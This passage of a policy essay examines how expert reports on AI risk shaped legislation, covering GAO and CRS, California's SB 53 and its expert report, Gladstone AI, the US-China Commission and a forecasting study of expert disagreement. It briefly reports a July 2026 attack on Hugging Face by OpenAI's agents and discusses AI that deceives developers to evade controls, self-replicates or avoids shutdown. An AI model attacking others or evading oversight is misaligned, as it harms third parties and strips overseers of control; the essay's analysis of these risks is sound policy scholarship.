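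Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote that its reports had often framed debates in Congress or offered options that helped to resolve them, but they were describing their own agency and named no law to support the claim. Congress stopped funding OTA two years later. Its reputation for objectivity among staff of both parties was therefore not enough to keep it open, although it might have closed sooner if it had taken sides.

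### Evidence that Congress used the reports

GAO's handbook says that members who request technology assessments may use them to allocate money, write legislation or plan a national strategy, but there is little evidence of what members actually did with them. Some of that evidence shows only that one agency read the other's work. For example, Harris's 2023 CRS overview cites GAO's assessments of AI in medicine, including a finding that clinics had not widely adopted certain diagnostic tools, so members who read the overview may learn what GAO found without opening its report. The praise for OTA shows that staff valued its work, but it doesn't show that the work changed a bill.

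Even a law that matched one of CRS's options would be weak evidence that the report had influenced Congress. Harris takes many of her options from bills that members had already introduced, so the idea would have come from Congress. Similarly, the government was already promoting NIST's guide before GAO suggested encouraging its use. An interview with a sponsor who changed a bill after reading one of these reports would be much better evidence, but neither agency's reports on AI contain anything like it.

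Recommendations are easier to track. According to Harris, in May 2025 GAO still listed as open 31 of the 35 recommendations on agencies' use of AI that it had made about 17 months earlier. This is a poor record, but it is public, and anyone can ask the agencies to explain it. If GAO had written only that agencies "could" meet their legal duties, there would be no open recommendations to count. In a March 2026 audit, GAO compared the White House budget office's AI guidance with ten challenges that GAO had selected, and made two recommendations. Evidently, GAO can choose to make recommendations even without a ready-made list of legal requirements.

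The clearest example in Harris's report of advice that led to action also began with a recommendation. Congress had created a task force to plan a national computing resource for AI researchers, and the task force reported in January 2023. The National Science Foundation launched a two-year pilot a year later, and members of Congress then introduced a bill to establish the resource in law. The task force's report probably helped, but a presidential order had also called for the pilot, so it is hard to say how much.

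Congress had many AI recommendations from other sources, including bodies such as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A bipartisan House task force made 89 in December 2024, and a national advisory committee produced more than 30 reports between 2022 and 2024. Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and none of those created broad powers to regulate AI. If CRS had added its own recommendation, it would have risked the trust of half its clients to give Congress one more, when Congress had not acted on most of those it already had.

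## California's 2025 frontier AI report and the law that followed

Congress did not use most of the AI advice it received, but California passed a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on advanced AI on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor exactly one year later. Between the two decisions, academics he had asked for advice published a report that took no position on any bill but favoured particular kinds of rules.

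Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a legislative hearing background paper from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down promptly, and let outside auditors check their safeguards. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

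In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. He wrote that a California law must be "based on empirical evidence and science". The same day, he announced that he had enlisted experts to help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

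Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), before the experts released a draft of their report on 18 March. The state Senate passed the bill on 28 May, the final report came out on 17 June, and the Assembly passed an amended bill on 12 September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Principles without a bill

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the working group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states that it "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation or regulation". It offers eight principles that officials "could consider" when writing laws.

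Some of the report's principles are too general to dispute, such as balancing AI's benefits against its risks, but others come close to instructions for drafting a law. The report recommends that companies publish more about their safety practices and that whistleblowers and outside researchers have legal protection. It favours requiring developers to report serious incidents and allowing users to do so voluntarily. It also advises against using computing power as the only test of which models a law covers.

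The report is therefore not balanced, although it is neutral about bills. Its principles "form a package", while GAO's policy options are alternatives for Congress to choose between. A legislator could compare a draft bill with the principles and see what was missing, which nobody could do with the international reports.

### How the report handled disagreement about extreme risks

Bommasani and colleagues write that experts "disagree on the probability" of severe and possibly irreversible harms from AI, but that California will nonetheless need ways to govern the technology. Much of the report argues for this second claim.

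The California Report on Frontier AI Policy bases its account of expert opinion on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. Both reports treat harms such as scams and bias as well established. The California report describes the evidence for large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control as "unclear but growing". Some experts think these harms are decades away, and others think they could arrive within months.

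Bommasani and colleagues trace this gap to two questions. The first is what models can do, such as whether they can reason scientifically, and the second is how much that ability would help someone trying to build a weapon. Researchers can test both, so this explanation tells a legislator more than the bare statement that experts disagree. Like the international reports, however, it gives no probabilities and doesn't say how many experts hold each view.

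The writers respond to this uncertainty as Bommasani's 2024 proposal did, by recommending measures that would produce more evidence.

The report is less neutral about whether to act. It says that if those who warn of the most extreme risks are right, the costs of inaction are "extremely high". It acknowledges that rules can burden companies, but is not as direct about the downsides of acting now if the warnings are wrong. Its historical cases also tend to support action. In addition to tobacco and oil companies, it describes how the internet's designers neglected security and how seat belts saved lives after carmakers had opposed them. Some people who commented on the draft asked for cases of policy failure, but none of the six main cases in the final version is about a rule that did more harm than good.

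The final version also added new evidence, much of it from AI companies. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in May Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to a new model. This evidence is a stronger basis for a law than a survey of opinion, though a sceptic could object that companies also promote their products by warning how powerful they are.

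### The principles and the provisions

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized SB 53 the day before the Assembly voted. Set beside the report's advice, its main provisions look like this:

| Subject | What the working group favoured | What SB 53 does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers publish the risks, their safeguards and how the two relate | Large developers publish a safety framework and must follow it | Adopted, but the state sets no standard for the content |
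| Security | Developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft | The framework must cover this; developers may redact sensitive details | Adopted |
| Tests before release | Developers publish results and say how independent any outside testers were | Large developers summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outsiders | Adopted for catastrophic risks only |
| Training data | More disclosure of where data comes from | No new duty; a 2024 law covers part of this | Left out |
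| Effects after release | Regular information on how people use models | Developers state only the intended uses | Left out |
| Third-party evaluation | Independent assessment, with legal protection for researchers | Large developers describe how they use outside assessors | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Protection that may extend to dangers that break no law | Protects reports of catastrophic danger, but only by employees who work on such risks | Adopted for a small group |
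| Incident reports | Mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report too | Adopted, with a very narrow definition |
| Who is covered | No reliance on computing power alone or on ordinary measures of company size; criteria that can change | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties; a state department suggests updates each year | Partly contrary to the advice |

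The law falls furthest short of the report on third-party evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues call such evaluation "essential" because developers alone cannot fully understand their own models, and they summarize their approach as "trust but verify". An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to meet opponents' concerns. The committee's summary also lists no protection for researchers who test models without a company's permission. The law lets Californians read what companies promise but gives independent evaluators no right to check whether companies do it.

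A developer's commitments can also be modest. The law requires it to explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks, so a developer with low standards can comply by describing them accurately. If it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. Disclosure was meant to start a "race to the top" between companies, but that depends on customers, journalists or investors reading the documents and caring about the differences.

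The law's whistleblower protections follow the report's most specific suggestion on the subject, to consider covering dangerous conduct that violates no existing law. Legislators dropped contractors from the protections. This does not contradict the report, which treated covering contractors as an open question, with a tradeoff between better accountability and higher costs.

The report also favored a narrow definition of reportable incidents, so that trivial reports would not bury important ones. But the legislature went further and limited some categories to events that cause harm. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. No injuries are known from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so it would probably not qualify in that category. It might qualify in another, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only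 if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Regulators who want to learn from near misses might well receive no report of this attack.

SB 53's rule on which companies it covers is the oddest result. Newsom had called the choice between regulating by size and regulating by actual risk "key to the debate", and had faulted SB 1047 for choosing size. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test. His experts had accepted computing power as a first filter at most, and had warned that measures of company size could miss small firms such as DeepSeek. SB 53 therefore has much the same fault that Newsom found in SB 1047, which he vetoed. He probably signed SB 53 because it demands far less of the companies it covers.

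### What the governor and the author said

The Office of the Governor of California wrote in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), that the law "builds on recommendations" from the report. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the working group and for "working with us to refine the legislation". The group's three leaders, who had taken no side on bills, said in the same release that the law "moves us towards" their principles, without claiming that it does everything they advised.

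Wiener's office had made a stronger case to legislators, saying that the bill drew on the report's recommendations and that the report "emphasized the growing evidence" of severe harm from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). The passage it quoted from describes the evidence as "unclear but growing". By leaving out "unclear", Wiener's office also left out the experts' disagreement. The bill's sponsors, a group of advocacy organizations, quoted both "unclear" and "growing".

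These statements show that the people behind the law cited the report. They are weaker evidence that the report changed the law, because Newsom and Wiener both had good reason to credit it. Newsom could use it to explain why he was signing a bill by Senator Wiener after vetoing his last one, and Wiener needed Newsom's signature. Newsom's signing message also seems to borrow a phrase from the report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes him on "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", and Bommasani and colleagues had written of a blueprint for "well-balanced policies beyond its borders".

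### Whether the report shaped the law or gave cover for a deal

The timing suggests that the report influenced the law. According to the Senate's analysts, Assembly amendments added the main duties, which are to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to report incidents. The bill that the Senate passed by 37 votes to 0 in May apparently lacked these duties, and the final report appeared three weeks later. Some details also match closely. SB 53 combines mandatory reporting by developers with voluntary reporting by the public, as the report favours. The final report also puts more emphasis than the March version on models that companies use internally, and SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of such use.

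Other evidence suggests a compromise was already under way. Wiener had introduced SB 53 ten weeks before the draft report. The analysts do not list the whistleblower protections or a public computing cluster called CalCompute among the Assembly's additions, so both were probably in the bill by May. SB 1047 had included plans for the cluster, and a public cluster is not among the report's eight principles. SB 1047 had also required safety protocols, which Newsom said in his veto the state needed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) finds key elements of the report in SB 53, but also says the law mirrors a measure New York's legislature had approved.

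The late amendments also support the second reading. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, describes a "tumultuous year of negotiations". The report's advice did not survive when the negotiations turned against it, as they did on audits. Despite the expert backing, eight senators voted against the amended bill, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

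The two readings are compatible because they explain different parts of the outcome. The report probably helped shift the legislation from safeguards to disclosure, and it supplied the design for incident reporting. It also met the condition Newsom had set in his veto, that a law should rest on science. Bargaining settled how strict the law would be. It is much harder to say whether Newsom would have signed a similar bill without the report.

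If the bill's text from before 18 March already contained the whistleblower clauses in their later form, the report cannot have been their source. Correspondence between the two offices in the summer of 2025 might show whether Newsom's staff made particular recommendations a condition of his signature.

The International AI Safety Report also had a traceable influence in Sacramento, unlike at the summits. The Assembly committee's hearing paper cites it repeatedly and notes that experts disagree considerably about the risk from rogue AI. Bommasani and colleagues used its account of the evidence and added advice, and SB 53's sponsors then quoted that account to support specific clauses. The report, which makes no recommendations, thus contributed to the case for a law, but only after others had worked out what legislators might do about its findings.

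## Think-tank and commissioned reports that list options or take a side

In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank in Washington, used two documents on AI and global risk to try to describe a disagreement among experts and work out what legislators might do about it. The documents belong to a project with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Two earlier reports for the US government took a side, one arguing for strict limits on AI and the other for a race to build it.

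### The Federation of American Scientists' two documents

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (January 2026) summarizes a meeting that the federation and the Future of Life Institute held in the US Capitol in September 2025. About 80 people from government, industry, universities and research groups attended to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Participants complained that everyone defines the term differently.

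In background papers for the meeting, Oliver Stephenson of FAS describes two views of AI's future. In one, AI systems will become able to design better versions of themselves, and progress could then accelerate far beyond human ability. In the other, AI is a "normal technology" like steam power or electricity, larger models will bring diminishing returns, and society will absorb the changes gradually.

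Stephenson also explains what each view would mean for policy, which the international reports mostly don't do. An official who thinks AGI is imminent may need something like nuclear strategy, with measures to manage a race between rival powers. One who expects AI to spread like electricity may care more about adoption, industry-specific rules and help for workers. He warns that many policies conflict. For example, restricting access to advanced models may prevent misuse but also hold back safety research. This is close to what Pielke means by an honest broker, since an official can see what she would give up with each choice.

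The report's formal "menu of policy options" offers less of a choice. Its six items are better definitions of advanced AI, government capacity to test it, war games and contingency plans, information-sharing with developers, a coordination hub, and closer work with allies. FAS does not rank them and says it presents them for discussion. But they hardly conflict, so a government could adopt all six, and the menu gives no costs or drawbacks. It omits developer liability and large public projects, both of which Stephenson discusses. It also omits doing nothing, although the report mentions people who think AGI is too distant or too incoherent an idea to deserve policymakers' attention now.

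Participants called steps like these "no-regrets" actions, meaning they would be worthwhile however AI develops. That is plausible for a war game, but a hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center would need staff and money, and a government might well regret building one if the threat never came. FAS concludes that uncertainty about advanced AI "does not justify inaction", which is a position on the evidence dilemma. The "broad agreement" behind that conclusion came from people whom FAS and FLI had brought together under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many sceptics took part.

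The second document, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, is a short briefing booklet from May that divides opinion into three camps: people who think AI is mostly hype, people who see it as a normal technology, and people who expect superintelligence. It then applies all three views to AI-assisted cyberattacks. The hype camp would call the danger overrated. The "normal technology" camp would expect better defences to spread over a couple of decades and make it manageable. The superintelligence camp would fear attacks beyond human control in the near future and want a revolutionary approach to regulation.

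The booklet's most useful page lists five questions for anyone who proposes a policy:

- Who or what is the relevant actor: people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves?
- What evidence does the proposal rely on?
- Is the main worry an accident, deliberate misuse or loss of control?
- What evidence would change the proposer's mind?
- Will that evidence arrive before it is too late to act?

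An official who asked these questions would learn much more than the fact that experts disagree. The last two are especially useful because an advocate who cannot answer them is asking for a commitment that no later finding could reverse.

Unlike the January report, the booklet makes recommendations. It puts government expertise first, because the rest depends on it, and adds six numbered but unranked measures: better testing, early-warning indicators, stricter rules for the most capable systems, oversight of high-stakes uses, investment in defence, and preparation for failures. FAS says these are "designed to hold across different views of AI's future". But going by the booklet's own description of the three camps, the first would probably find the stricter rules needless, and the superintelligence camp would find the whole package too weak. The package is therefore not neutral, though it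 is a sensible choice for most officials, who don't know which camp is right.

FAS should also disclose its funding more consistently. The January report states that FLI paid for both the report and the meeting, and that the views are the authors' own. But it lists *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre that argues against building AGI, among proposals for a national strategy without mentioning that Aguirre co-founded FLI. Its opening page also describes the wrong event, a roundtable on AI and biology, and so credits the background papers to the wrong people. The May booklet has no funding statement and mentions FLI only as a partner in a forthcoming report. None of this shows that FLI influenced the text, but someone who read only the booklet would have no reason to ask whether it did.

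### Gladstone AI's action plan

Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs US officials on AI, took a side. In October 2022 the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the chemical, biological, nuclear and other risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

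Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, see a "clear and urgent need" for the government to intervene against the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over AI. They propose that the executive branch first impose temporary safeguards and controls on the supply of advanced chips. Congress would then create an agency to license AI developers and establish civil and criminal liability for harm. Eventually, an international agency would check that countries kept to similar rules.

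The most drastic proposal is to make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. TIME reports that the limit could, for example, be just above the amount used to train GPT-4, then a leading model. Developers would need permission to train and deploy new models above a lower limit. The government would also urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for breaking the ban.

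Harris and colleagues offer a clear way to choose such limits, based on the "breakout timeline", which is how long someone starting from nothing would need to train a system equal to the best in the world. Their example rules aim for a timeline of 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. This plan is easier to argue with than a general call for caution, because an official who wants more warning, or thinks the rules too costly, can change the number and work out a different limit.

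The recommendations are much stronger than the evidence for them. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 officials, security experts and people in the AI industry. These conversations can show how well companies protect their models, but not how a system that nobody has built will behave. According to Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, the full report acknowledges "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would be dangerous, or that it would be safe. Gladstone relied instead on theory and on experiments with less capable systems. It also asked technical sources for the odds that AI would have "global and irreversible effects". Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, but one of the Harrises later said that they had asked only "5-10" people. Even 4% would justify very expensive precautions if the figure were reliable, so a sample this small is a serious weakness.

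Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the computing limit without an outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on publishing weights would send developers to Europe. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, had rejected the premise the year before, saying that there was "no science" in claims of extinction risk and that governments should deal with present harms. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that AGI was a long way off but that the plan's proposals included good ways forward. His response suggests that Gladstone might have persuaded more people by separating the measures that depend on AGI from those that don't.

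Gladstone's authors also had interests in the outcome. They wanted the government to spend heavily on educating officials about AI, and Gladstone's business is providing that education. Mark Beall, the third author, left the company and launched a political fundraising committee for AI safety on the day the report came out.

A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report (*AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*). According to its cover page, the report does not reflect the department's views. TIME asked whether the bureau had added AI to its list, the one decision the report was supposed to inform, and got no answer. In June 2024, Gladstone AI (2024) took a shorter guide to Congress, urging members to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. The White House plan of July 2025 instead promised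 to remove "bureaucratic red tape", according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, also thought that AGI could transform national security, but it wanted the United States to build AGI first. The first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024 was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Cate Burgan reports in MeriTalk. Congress would allow long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI development its top priority rating for resources.

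The Commission based its case on the danger of falling behind China. It cited China's civilian and military investment in AI and wrote that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the lead depending on the technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That comparison covers all critical and emerging technologies, so it does not show that China was close to AGI or even trying to reach it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, argued that countries that first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That may be true of past technologies, but it gave Congress no evidence about whether AGI was achievable, what it would cost, or whether anyone could control it.

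Speakers at the 2025 Capitol meeting disputed the idea that the US and China are racing toward the same goal. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought AGI mattered less to China's strategy than to Silicon Valley's, and that China cared more about spreading existing AI through its economy. China aims for 90% adoption by 2030. They relied on public information and also saw growing Chinese interest in more advanced systems, so they could have underestimated that interest.

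They were also sceptical of the Manhattan Project as a model. It was secret, centralized and run by the government, while private companies develop AI in a largely open, global field. This objection is only partly fair to the Commission, which wanted to pay those companies rather than replace them. A race could leave less time for safety whether the government ran the work itself or paid companies to do it.

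The Commission's recommendation suited the politics of the time better than Gladstone's. In February 2025, Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China, while Congress and the new administration planned little regulation. The White House plan that July shared the Commission's aim and was about "winning the AI race", according to CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI*. But there is no evidence that the plan came from the Commission's advice. President Trump had ordered it in January, and wanting to beat China does not require a government project to build AGI. In September 2025, the Capitol speakers still described the competition as one between companies, with governments reacting to them.

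### Why an adviser avoids saying "I don't know"

Officials could better judge how much to discount these recommendations if advisers admitted what they didn't know. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) uses a mathematical model to explain why advisers often won't, even when they want the same policy as the official.

In one example, an official who must decide how strictly to regulate a chemical asks an expert whether it is harmful. A competent expert can find the answer if the scientific literature contains one, and can recognize when it doesn't. An incompetent expert learns nothing either way. An expert may therefore have no answer because the question is impossible to answer or because the expert is incompetent. Both kinds of expert care mainly about looking competent.

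Let *g* be the share of experts who are competent and *e* the chance that the question has an answer. If everyone without an answer admits it, the official's belief that such a person is competent falls from *g* to

*g*(1 − *e*) / [*g*(1 − *e*) + 1 − *g*].

Suppose that 60% of experts are competent, 30% of questions have answers, and the chemical is as likely to be harmful as not. If the expert says "I don't know", the official's estimate of the chance that he is competent falls from 60% to about 51%. The table shows what her estimate would be, on average, if he guessed when she expected him to be honest.

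| What the official learns later | Expert without an answer | If he says "I don't know" | If he guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either kind | 51% | 100% |
| Whether the chemical is harmful | Either kind | 51% | At least 76% |
| Whether the question had an answer | Competent | 60% | 0% |
| Whether the question had an answer | Incompetent | 42% | 30% |

In the second row, an expert who has no answer may as well guess, even though the official checks whether his prediction came true. If he guesses right, she takes him to be competent, and if he guesses wrong, she learns only that he had no answer, which he would have told her by admitting it. This is surprising because checking predictions seems the obvious way to discourage guessing.

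Checking whether the question had an answer works because only competent experts can tell in advance. When the literature is empty, a competent expert can say so and expect the check to confirm it, whereas the check would expose him if he claimed to know. An incompetent expert can't tell whether an answer exists, but he admits ignorance if most questions are hard, because a confident claim would probably be caught. If experts also care at least a little about the policy, they are all honest when *e*, the share of questions that have answers, is no greater than *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the share of experts who are competent. That threshold is 37.5% here. If half the questions had answers, the incompetent experts would guess half the time.

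The result depends partly on Backus and Little's assumption that two experts with the same incentives behave the same way, so the official cannot treat a wrong guess as proof of incompetence. If she could, checking predictions would sometimes work. Experts who care enough about the policy are honest under any check. The argument is theoretical, with no data from real advisers.

Still, the model shows a weakness in balanced reports. A panel can safely write that experts disagree whether or not the question has an answer. The Federation of American Scientists notes, for example, that existing tests often fail to show how AI will perform in real conditions. Better tests could settle much of that, but nobody can yet settle whether AI will become superintelligent. If a panel calls both questions disputed, its readers can't tell whether it tried to answer the first. An outside reviewer should therefore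 check which disputes the available evidence could have resolved.

Reports that take a side need the same check on their main claims. Backus and Little suggest asking some experts only whether the evidence on a question is solid, choosing people who are unlikely to be hired again, and paying them a flat fee. Congress could have asked an outside specialist whether there was solid evidence that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. The State Department could have done the same for Gladstone's range of 4% to 20%.

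The Gladstone report's executive summary says that the degree of risk is "highly uncertain" and that some recommendations "may be flawed". The most important qualification, the lack of direct evidence about AGI, is in the full report of more than 240 pages but not in the summary, so an official who read only the summary would have missed it.

An adviser who admits ignorance can still coherently recommend strict rules. In Backus and Little's model, an official who doesn't know whether a chemical is harmful should regulate it moderately, because too much regulation is as bad as too little. Gladstone argues that an AI catastrophe could be irreversible, so too little regulation would be worse than too much, and the government needs a wide margin of safety. But someone who thinks that losing a race with China would be irreversible could use the same reasoning to support the Commission, so officials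 would have to compare the two dangers directly.

The model leaves out bias because its expert and official want the same thing, whereas a real adviser may have the interests of a funder, a business or a campaign in mind. A reviewer's confirmation that a question has no answer does not show why an adviser chose one policy over another, so officials also need advisers to disclose those interests.

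### The case for advocacy

Some advocates think officials have a more basic problem than poor accounts of uncertainty. In 2026 the director of a think tank that briefs governments on AI risk argued that policymakers must first agree there is a problem, and that most have never had a serious conversation about it. The director declared an interest, since briefing policymakers is the think tank's work, and told readers to discount the argument accordingly.

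The director argues that companies have not adopted many safety measures that researchers already know about, and that more papers will not change this. Political will might, but the director says officials develop it by hearing the same warning repeatedly from independent people, and that one meeting achieves almost nothing. The director also thinks recommendations are easily abandoned when officials adopt them without understanding the reasons, because nobody can defend them once they become inconvenient. This is a fair criticism of the FAS menu, which an official could accept in full without deciding whether the danger is real.

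Much of the evidence comes from the director's own meetings. The director also found that fewer than 1% of 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue mentioned risks to humanity's existence. A reader who counted more broadly found that about 7% raised loss of control. Both shares are small, but people who didn't mention the risk may have considered and dismissed it, as the director accepts some officials have.

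Reports that agree about a risk can still recommend opposite policies. Gladstone and the Commission both told the US government that AGI could upset global security, but Gladstone proposed limiting its development and the Commission proposed speeding it up. Convincing a minister that superintelligence is near may lead her to try to build it first.

Advocacy can also make officials trust an adviser less. The director concedes that officials invite the think tank to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they don't see it as a campaign group. The proposed solution is for some organizations to campaign in public and others to advise from inside. That would work only if officials could tell the two groups apart. The director says that many think tanks whose staff privately worry about extinction obscure this in public, and that about ten organizations sent an international consultation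 a joint letter that named no specific risk. Pielke would probably call this stealth advocacy. If officials discovered it, they would have reason to distrust those groups' neutral reports as well.

Open advocacy may reduce trust less than its critics fear. In Post and Bienzeisler's German experiment, a scientist who favoured a policy earned more trust by admitting the limits of the research. Gladstone could have tried this simply by moving one sentence about missing evidence from the body of its report to the summary.

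## Measuring what AI experts disagree about

An official could see from Gladstone AI's range of 4% to 20% how far apart its sources were, but not why. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had already looked for the reasons behind such gaps through an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The study followed a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants could earn money for persuasive arguments, but few changed their minds. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for concern, and others that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. If either was right, more serious discussion should have narrowed the gap.

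### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the organizers recruited the two groups. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended people for the concerned group. Because the organizers picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups can't be used to estimate how common either view is among experts.

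An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is so strict that it excludes a scenario in which AI systems take control of the world but leave most people alive and the economy running.

For eight weeks the participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks each of them also had a call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly moved:

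| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest and highest | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small fall in the concerned group's forecasts. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell. The most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%, so a report that described only two camps would not show how close some of their members were.

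Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories without real examples deserve little weight. The concerned group argued that survival also requires many things to go right, that nobody knows how to align very capable AI, and that competition makes companies careless. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, so Rosenberg and colleagues call this only moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause.

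Scientists who try adversarial collaboration in other fields do not often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Many thought they had learned where each theory held, which is a more modest goal than agreement but perhaps more useful to a minister.

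### Where the gap came from

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

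The size of the gap depends partly on how catastrophe is defined. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%, a ratio of about 30 to one, compared with more than 160 to one for existential catastrophe.

The groups came closest when asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. This question was broader in both the period and the harms it covered, so it is hard to tell which change brought the answers together. A minister can conclude that the sceptics did not think AI was harmless, but not that the two groups would support the same law, since hardly any law passed now could be relied on to reduce a risk that might arise in 2600.

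The organizers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and staff proposed about 250 and tested 33 of them as forecasting questions. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics distrusted theories about such behaviour but would take a demonstration seriously, while the concerned would worry less if several more years passed without one. Yet on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

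The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might not count as a positive answer, since OpenAI could still act to contain its agents.

The other strong cruxes mostly differed between the two groups. The concerned cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about new lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. A study that reassured one group might therefore not sway the other. AI's near-term effect on the economy, though often debated, was a weak crux for both groups, much weaker than whether a participant's peers would change their minds.

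This result follows partly from arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because the average of their possible future forecasts must equal today's. The sceptics therefore could not expect any single question to change their forecasts much. The organizers also did not ask how forecasts would change if several questions had surprising answers at once.

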